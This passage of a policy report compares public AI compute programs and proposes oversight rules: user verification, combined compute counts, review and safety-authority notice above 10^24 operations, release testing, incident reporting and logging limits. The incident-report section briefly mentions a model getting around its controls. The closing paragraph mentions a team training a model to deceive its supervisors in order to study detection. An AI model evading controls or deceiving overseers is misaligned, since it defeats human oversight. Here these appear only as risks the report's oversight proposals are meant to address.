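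The case for public AI depends on whether government can run advanced computing well and use it independently of the companies it buys from. European public computing centers already offer a partial test, since public bodies or universities operate them but buy the chips from Nvidia and other private suppliers. Sitaraman and Pascal's case would be stronger if these centers kept their specialists and if researchers using them regularly found dangers that companies had missed or kept quiet about. If the specialists left for industry and the researchers could test only old models, Lockwood's advice to work through partnerships would look better. Even then, the government could still separate cloud providers from model developers.

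## What the cases share, and what a public program would need

The five public programs differ widely in size and design, but they leave similar gaps. The table compares them on the five questions about safety visibility. The last rows show how long a single user would need on each program's largest machine at 40% utilization.

| | CalCompute (planned) | EuroHPC | US NAIRR | Britain's AIRR | IndiaAI |
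|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is using the machine? | Selected users; no duty to disclose owners | Eligible applicants; little about parent companies | Every research team member, by name and role | Named team members with official e-mail addresses | Users with a government-verified identity |
| How much are they using? | Undecided | GPU-hours for each project | Hours awarded and used; donated credits are hard to add | Hours at both sites | Approved hours, with full records at each company |
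| For what? | Undecided | An application, with fuller review above 50,000 GPU-hours | A plan that at least two reviewers read | A plan that staff or reviewers read | A plan, which a committee reads from 5,000 GPU-hours |
| What came out? | Undecided | A report after the project ends | Progress reports, a final report and open results | Expected outputs, stated in advance | Expected impact, stated in advance |
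| Who is told, and when? | Undecided | EuroHPC and the computing center, from the application on | Program staff, and the public through a list of awards | UKRI and BIST, before the start | IndiaAI before the start, and the public through a register |
| Largest machine | Undecided | JUPITER | Vista | Isambard-AI | Yotta's 8,192 H100s |
| Time to 10^25 | – | 12 days | 16 months | 53 days | 35 days |
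| Time to 10^26 | – | 4 months | 13 years | 18 months | 12 months |

The four working programs all approve users in advance and count their computing hours. None has a published rule for reporting large training runs to an AI safety authority, and none routinely includes the hours a user gets elsewhere in its count.

Programs run by AI companies and universities have a similar weakness. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten schemes that give researchers AI models, credits or computing time, including the NAIRR. Nine stated who could apply, but six didn't say how long access lasted, and seven reported nothing about how people used it or what they achieved.

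The programs differ most in how soon the missing notice could matter. India has already granted one start-up enough machine time for 2.6 × 10^25 operations, and EuroHPC publishes no upper limit for its largest industrial awards. The NAIRR could safely wait to require notice until it has a bigger machine, though the rule would be easier to write before anyone has a large project to defend.

### Published proposals and gaps in the cases

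Most proposals for watching large users of compute concern cloud companies or AI developers. Davies and Vipra come closest to a proposal for public programs. They suggest that programs attach conditions to access, such as publishing findings, sharing trained models and testing for safety. Regulators and standards bodies would help write these conditions. In most of the countries they studied, officials were already considering conditions, usually open publication or a particular license. Davies and Vipra also warn that strict conditions could deter valuable research, and they leave the details to others.

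Grant-makers have little practice at governing how recipients use AI. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) covers more than 40,000 US federal funding notices. According to Lavinda's summary, agencies promoted AI but rarely used grant conditions to govern its later use.

The next table lists eight requirements that would close most of the gaps. "Published" means someone has proposed the requirement or put it into law, usually for companies. "Inferred" means the requirement follows from the gaps in the five programs.

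| Requirement | Applies to | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Verified users | Everyone; owners only for large awards | Published, for cloud customers |
| One count of a user's hours | Everyone, automatically | Inferred; Egan and Heim proposed sharing between cloud companies |
| A stated purpose | Everyone, briefly | Published, for cloud customers |
| Review from a set size | Projects above 10^24 operations | Inferred; Egan and Heim proposed a higher limit for clouds |
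| A named body to be told | Projects above 10^24 operations | Published for developers; inferred for programs |
| Conditions on releasing models | Large or deliberately risky models | Published in outline by Davies and Vipra; details inferred |
| Incident reports | Everyone | Published for developers; inferred for programs |
| Limits on logs | Operators and authorities | Published as a principle; details inferred |

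### Verified users

A program should know who holds each account and, for companies with large awards, who ultimately owns the company. It also needs a rule against lending accounts. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, which govern Isambard-AI, forbid users to share accounts without permission. A project leader may create more accounts only for employees of organizations named in the award. The contract is with the user's institution, so Bristol can still hold that institution responsible if a researcher leaves.

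Checks on a person's identity vary in strength. According to UKRI's instructions, applicants can log in to the portal with an e-mail address and a one-time code sent to that address. This proves only that someone can open the mailbox. India's government login gives better evidence of identity, and a country without such a system could ask employers to confirm users' names.

The main burden on small users is delay, especially if several offices have to approve the same project. Lavinda gives an example from an American university whose policy required a review of even free AI tools. Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace for a research group and asked the university whether supervised students could use it with public data. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket. This is a single case, and 18 days isn't long for a university. Still, the work would have started sooner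 at an institution with an established process for such requests, while a small college might have to create one. A program can limit the delay by checking identities itself and requiring no extra university approval for small awards.

A more serious worry is that identity checks will turn into screening by nationality. Bristol already warns users that special regulations control use of the machine by nationals of certain countries. A program has to obey export and sanctions law, but it can do so in a separate step. The safety check only needs to establish who is responsible for the work, and a person's nationality is not evidence of whether their model is dangerous.

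### One count of a user's hours

Each program should give every person and organization a lasting identifier, convert their machine time into operations, and total those operations over the past 12 months. It should also ask applicants what compute they expect to get elsewhere for the same model.

Suppose a team has three awards from three different programs, converted at 40% utilization:

| Award | Operations |
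|---|---|
| 300,000 H100-hours on a national machine | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| 900,000 A100-hours on a regional machine | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 265,000 H100-hours of cloud credit | 3.8 × 10^23 |
| Total | 1.2 × 10^24 |

Each award is less than half of 10^24, but the total is above it. No single supplier would know this without a shared count.

Several organizations already do parts of the job. At NCAR, an American weather and climate research center, a search by username lists all of a person's projects, and staff or users can open individual job records, according to NCAR's *Managing your allocation*. Norway's Sigma2 (2026) encourages researchers with overlapping work to submit one proposal and share the computing time. In Britain, a small company may apply through the Sovereign AI offer or UKRI's *AI open access call*, but UKRI won't consider it through both, so someone presumably checks for companies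 that applied to both.

Canada has solved the problem of comparing different chips. In 2024 it began to allocate and charge for GPU time in a common unit that reflects each GPU model's performance, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025). Nagar and Eaves describe a more ambitious effort in China, a national grid that links AI computing centers, data centers and supercomputers so that the state can direct computing to the uses it values most. Such a grid could presumably also show what one user does at many sites.

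The Chinese example suggests why researchers might object to a central record of everyone's computing. Such a record gives officials a view of a whole country's research, and it could also mislead them. A professor whose twenty students each run a small project may seem to be running one enormous project. The shared record should therefore contain only identifiers and totals, and a high total should prompt a check on whether the projects belong together. Small users would have nothing more to do after receiving an identifier. The programs would do most of the work, and would have to agree on how to convert donated credits and older chips into a common unit.

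### A stated purpose

The application should say whether the team will train a new model, adapt or run an existing one, or do something else. If the team is adapting a model, it should name the original. For a small award, two sentences are enough.

The statement matters more if it binds the user. Bristol's terms limit each project to the description its leader gave and require users to provide information about their files when the university reasonably asks for it to check compliance. In Canada, technical staff compare the short online request with the full description and identify discrepancies. Both are routine administration, and neither requires anyone to read a user's code without a reason.

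Forecasts of computing needs are less reliable than descriptions of the work. The Canadian alliance reports that applicants find it hard to estimate their GPU needs and usually ask for more than they use. A program should therefore use the forecast to decide whether to review a project, then check the hours the team used.

Research also changes direction, and holding teams to their original purpose would penalize them for learning something. A team should be able to amend its statement of purpose online without waiting for approval, unless the change takes it across the review line or involves deliberately creating a dangerous ability. A team could lie in its statement, but it would have to keep lying in its reports and in its answers to the operator, and it would lose its allocation if caught.

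### A review that begins at 10^24 operations

A program could treat most projects as it does now and look more closely at any project granted more than 10^24 operations. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at 40% utilization the number of H100-class chips is:

10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 320

That is about 700,000 GPU-hours. The same threshold is about 2.2 million GPU-hours on A100s and about 310,000 on B200s, so a program with mixed hardware should publish a separate figure for each type of chip.

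The line is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the usual American one, which leaves a margin for users who get compute from several sources. Of the five European models trained on public machines, only ALIA-40B and Apertus would have crossed it.

Published data give only an upper limit on how many projects cross the line. The clearest figures are from Canada, whose program isn't one of the five. Its 2025 competition received 702 applications and allocated 13,673 units of GPU time, each lasting a year. The Fir cluster's 640 H100s are rated at 7,808 units, or 12.2 per chip. A project of 10^24 operations takes about 79 H100-years, or 970 units. At most 14 projects, or 2% of applications, could have received that much. The share would be higher among projects that used GPUs, because many applicants wanted only conventional processors.

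In Britain, the two relevant calls are AI for Science and AI Open Access, each with an indicative budget of 8 million GPU-hours. UKRI's Innovator awards were too small to count. Each of the two larger calls could support at most 11 projects above the line, for a total of 22. Adding these to the 414 projects in the program's first evaluation gives 436, of which 22 is about 5%. This estimate excludes the Sovereign AI fund, whose largest awards would also cross the line.

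According to slides from EuroHPC JU (2026), 2,334 projects had received about 145 million node-hours since 2021, where a node is one server in a supercomputer. About a third of EuroHPC's nodes have GPUs. If those nodes received a third of the hours and each had four A100s, at most about 90 projects, or 4%, could have passed 10^24 operations. Newer chips at some sites would raise that number a little.

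| Program | Projects or applications | Most that could exceed 10^24 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2025 competition | 702 | 14 | 2% |
| Britain, two largest open calls | About 436 in all | 22 | 5% |
| EuroHPC, since 2021 | 2,334 | About 90 | 4% |

These figures are upper limits, because a program would reach them only by giving all its time to projects just above the threshold. The true share is probably around 1%, and in some years it may be zero. NAIRR awards can be far smaller. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions a 5,000-hour award to the laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. That would provide 7 × 10^21 operations on an H100.

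The reviewers would ask who else is supplying compute, what the finished model should be able to do, which tests the team will run, and whether it plans to publish the parameters. One staff member with access to outside experts could handle a dozen such cases a year. Britain's AI Open Access call has applicants assess one another's proposals, a method that wouldn't suit these cases. Scientists can judge a rival's research plan, but they shouldn't be the only people to judge its dangers, and a start-up might not want to describe a valuable model to them.

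Programs already give larger projects more scrutiny. Canada reserves its competition for requests above a minimum size, partly to limit the number that need peer review. The minimum for GPUs is 25 units for a year, or about 2.6 × 10^22 operations. EuroHPC JU gives its smallest industrial users access on a first-come, first-served basis and evaluates applications only at the Large Scale level. According to *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing center, EuroHPC decides on development projects within three weeks but can take six months to decide on "extreme scale" applications. A two-week safety review could run at the same time and delay almost no applicants.

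A size limit misses dangerous work on a small scale, such as stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model. Reviewers may spot such a plan in an honest team's stated purpose, but they will miss it if the team lies. The review is still worth having for large runs, where the program's own records are most informative.

Better algorithms will also weaken the limit, and lowering it would help only briefly. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the equivalent limit after two years would be 2.8 × 10^22 operations, or about 19,000 H100-hours. Britain gives small companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours through its Rapid Access route, so the program would soon be reviewing ordinary beginners. It would be better to keep the general limit near 10^24, check it every year, and add narrow questions for smaller projects about particular abilities, such as finding software flaws.

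### A named body to be told

Once a project passes review, the program should send a short notice to a safety authority before the machine time begins. It would give the team's name, the operations granted, the purpose, the dates and a contact at the computing center. The obvious recipients are the AI Office in the European Union, CAISI in the United States, the AI Security Institute in Britain and India's AI safety institute. California could use its Office of Emergency Services.

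Belfield wants governments to receive four kinds of information about frontier AI: advance notice of training runs, details of developers' physical and computer security, reports on large data centers and foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. A public program can give advance notice of its own users' training runs and supply some of the security details and reports, but test results have to come from the developer.

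Sharing applications inside government is already normal in Britain, where BIST helps to assess them. Bristol's terms allow the university to give project details to UKRI, or to other authorities that require them. A routine notice to the AI Security Institute would therefore need an instruction from the government or an agreement with UKRI, but probably no new law. Small users would never deal with the notice, and large ones would do little beyond completing the application.

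A notice requirement can slowly turn into a license requirement. Program staff may hesitate to support a project until the authority says it has no objection, and a government could then use its silence to block research it dislikes. To reduce that risk, the program should decide before it sends the notice and not wait for an answer. If the authority sees an urgent danger, it can ask the operator to pause the work and give its reasons in writing. The program should also publish the number of notices and pauses each year.

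Some people would prefer research communities to supervise themselves, but an outside body should hear about the largest projects, even if researchers supervise the rest. Garrido-Merchán applies to AI the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. Where she found lasting success, the people who monitored a fishery or irrigation system were usually its users or answered to them. This arrangement suits the fair sharing of machine time, because users suffer when someone takes too much. But if a criminal uses a model trained on the machine to attack a hospital, the victims are outsiders with no say in the community's rules.

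### Conditions on releasing models

Davies and Vipra propose both sharing trained models and testing them for safety. These aims conflict when a test finds something alarming. Bristol's terms currently favor sharing, since Isambard-AI users agree to make useful results public. The terms would be safer with an explicit exception that lets a team delay a release.

For a model trained with more than 10^24 operations, or one that a team deliberately gives a dangerous ability, the program and the team could agree on tests during the review. The team would run them before publishing the parameters, send the results to the safety authority and wait perhaps 30 days. Meanwhile, the team could publish most of its scientific findings. These conditions have to be in the original agreement. Bristol, for example, acquires no rights over users' material, so it couldn't easily claim control of a finished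 model later.

UK LLC, a British service that gives researchers secure access to data from long-term health studies, lets them bring AI models in but doesn't currently let them take models out. The rule is meant to protect privacy, since a model trained on patients' records might reveal something about them. It shows that researchers will work with limits on release, but it is easier to enforce in a closed environment. A program on an ordinary supercomputer would have to rely mainly on the contract, because users can copy their own files.

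Testing is expensive for a small team that has never done it. Davies and Vipra recommend that programs provide technical help and training along with machine time, and help with safety testing would be a sensible addition. The program could offer a standard set of tests, staff to run them and extra GPU-hours that don't count against the project's allocation.

Many researchers would object that public programs exist partly to produce open models, and that a delay gives an advantage to companies that publish nothing. The delay also achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model from someone else. A program can answer most of this objection by comparing the new model with the best open-weight models on the same tests. If the new model shows no greater dangerous abilities than they do, the team can release it immediately. Most university models would pass, because they seldom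 lead the field in general abilities.

### Incident reports

Users should tell the operator promptly if someone steals a model, an account is compromised, or a model gets around its controls. The operator would warn other centers where necessary and pass serious cases to the safety authority. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, a reasonable limit for a short first report.

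Bristol's users must already report a leaked password or a sign of a security breach. The terms don't require them to report dangerous behavior by a model, but the university could add that duty in one sentence. Reporting would take a small team only a phone call or an e-mail, provided that somebody answers outside office hours.

People may not report a problem if they could lose their access by doing so. Bristol's terms make this worse, because they hold users responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, even if a third party did it without permission. Users must also cover the university's costs if someone else makes a claim over their use of the machine. A researcher whose password has leaked therefore has some reason not to report it. A program could promise not to penalize honest mistakes that users report quickly, and save its penalties for concealment.

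Those penalties should start small. Garrido-Merchán lists graduated sanctions and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes among the features of lasting shared institutions. Sigma2 has a mild penalty, as researchers who fail to report their publications may receive less machine time. Britain's penalties can be harsher. Lloyd (2026), answering for the government in the House of Lords, says in *Artificial Intelligence* that suspected breaches can lead to an investigation, suspension or the withdrawal of compute. Lloyd was also asked about monitoring and audits. The written answer describes binding agreements and remedies but no regular audit, so the government appears to depend on someone noticing a breach.

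### Limits on what is logged and who may read it

A public program needs fewer records than it could collect. For routine oversight, it can keep the account, project, chips and hours of each job. It could delete detailed chip readings after 90 days unless staff are investigating a specific problem. The safety authority would receive notices about large projects but have no direct access to the logs. The center would record every request for more information.

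Canada requires scientific and technical reviewers to sign nondisclosure agreements before they see applications, which is a useful precedent. The University of Bristol's *Data Processing Terms* end the processing of personal data in users' files when the project ends. A center could apply the same rule to its records about users, with a longer period for the few projects above 10^24 operations. These limits would put no burden on small users, and would protect teams that can't afford a lawyer to negotiate their own terms.

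Critics of compute governance fear that any monitoring will expand into surveillance. The records proposed here come from software that computing centers already use to share their machines, and they don't require any change to the chips or access to users' code. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a strong objection to a different technology, chips that could examine the computations running on them. It argues that by requiring this mechanism, the government would be requiring a security weakness in every advanced AI chip, and perhaps giving itself a back door. It adds that the mechanism could push users into an underground market.

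Part of the argument still applies, since a central file of the country's largest AI projects would interest thieves and foreign governments. But the file would contain perhaps a few dozen entries a year and no models or data, so it would be easier to protect than a detailed log of everyone's work. Keeping it easy to protect is a practical reason not to collect more.

### Compute reserved for safety research

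A program can also improve AI safety by giving computing time to the people who study it. Davies and Vipra note that without public compute, research in areas such as AI safety may suffer because it doesn't fit companies' priorities. This benefit is separate from oversight, and a program could provide either one alone.

The NAIRR shows how quickly priority for safety research can fade when it has no fixed share. On May 6, 2024, the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the winners of the first call, which had given priority to safety research. Eight days later, the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) advertised a call that listed AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as one area alongside cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and the environment.

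A small reserved share would prevent this. Five percent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity is about 2.4 million GPU-hours. If a typical safety project needs 10^22 operations, or about 7,000 GPU-hours, that share would support about 340 projects a year. Doctoral students at the University of Utah have used a NAIRR machine for this kind of work, testing whether language models remain reliable and trustworthy after being compressed to make them cheaper to run. There may not be 340 good proposals, so the program should return unused time to other researchers every month or two.

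Safety researchers sometimes need a lot of compute at short notice, for instance when a developer releases a powerful open-weight model. UKRI and BIST reserve the right to pause other users' access to the AIRR for urgent national needs. They could state in advance that testing a newly released model may count as such a need, and could extend the interrupted projects afterward.

Reserving computing time for safety research would leave less for other scientists. In Canada's 2025 competition, applicants received only 31% of the GPU time they requested. Officials would also have to decide what counts as safety research, and applicants would soon learn to word their proposals to fit. A panel could require applicants to state a specific question about a model's dangers or controls, and reject proposals that only promise a more reliable product.

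An overseer would learn from the reserve what the safety researchers are doing, but not who is training models on the other 95% of the machine. Safety projects need the same checks as other projects. A team that trains a model to deceive its supervisors, in order to learn how to detect deception, should test and store that model carefully.
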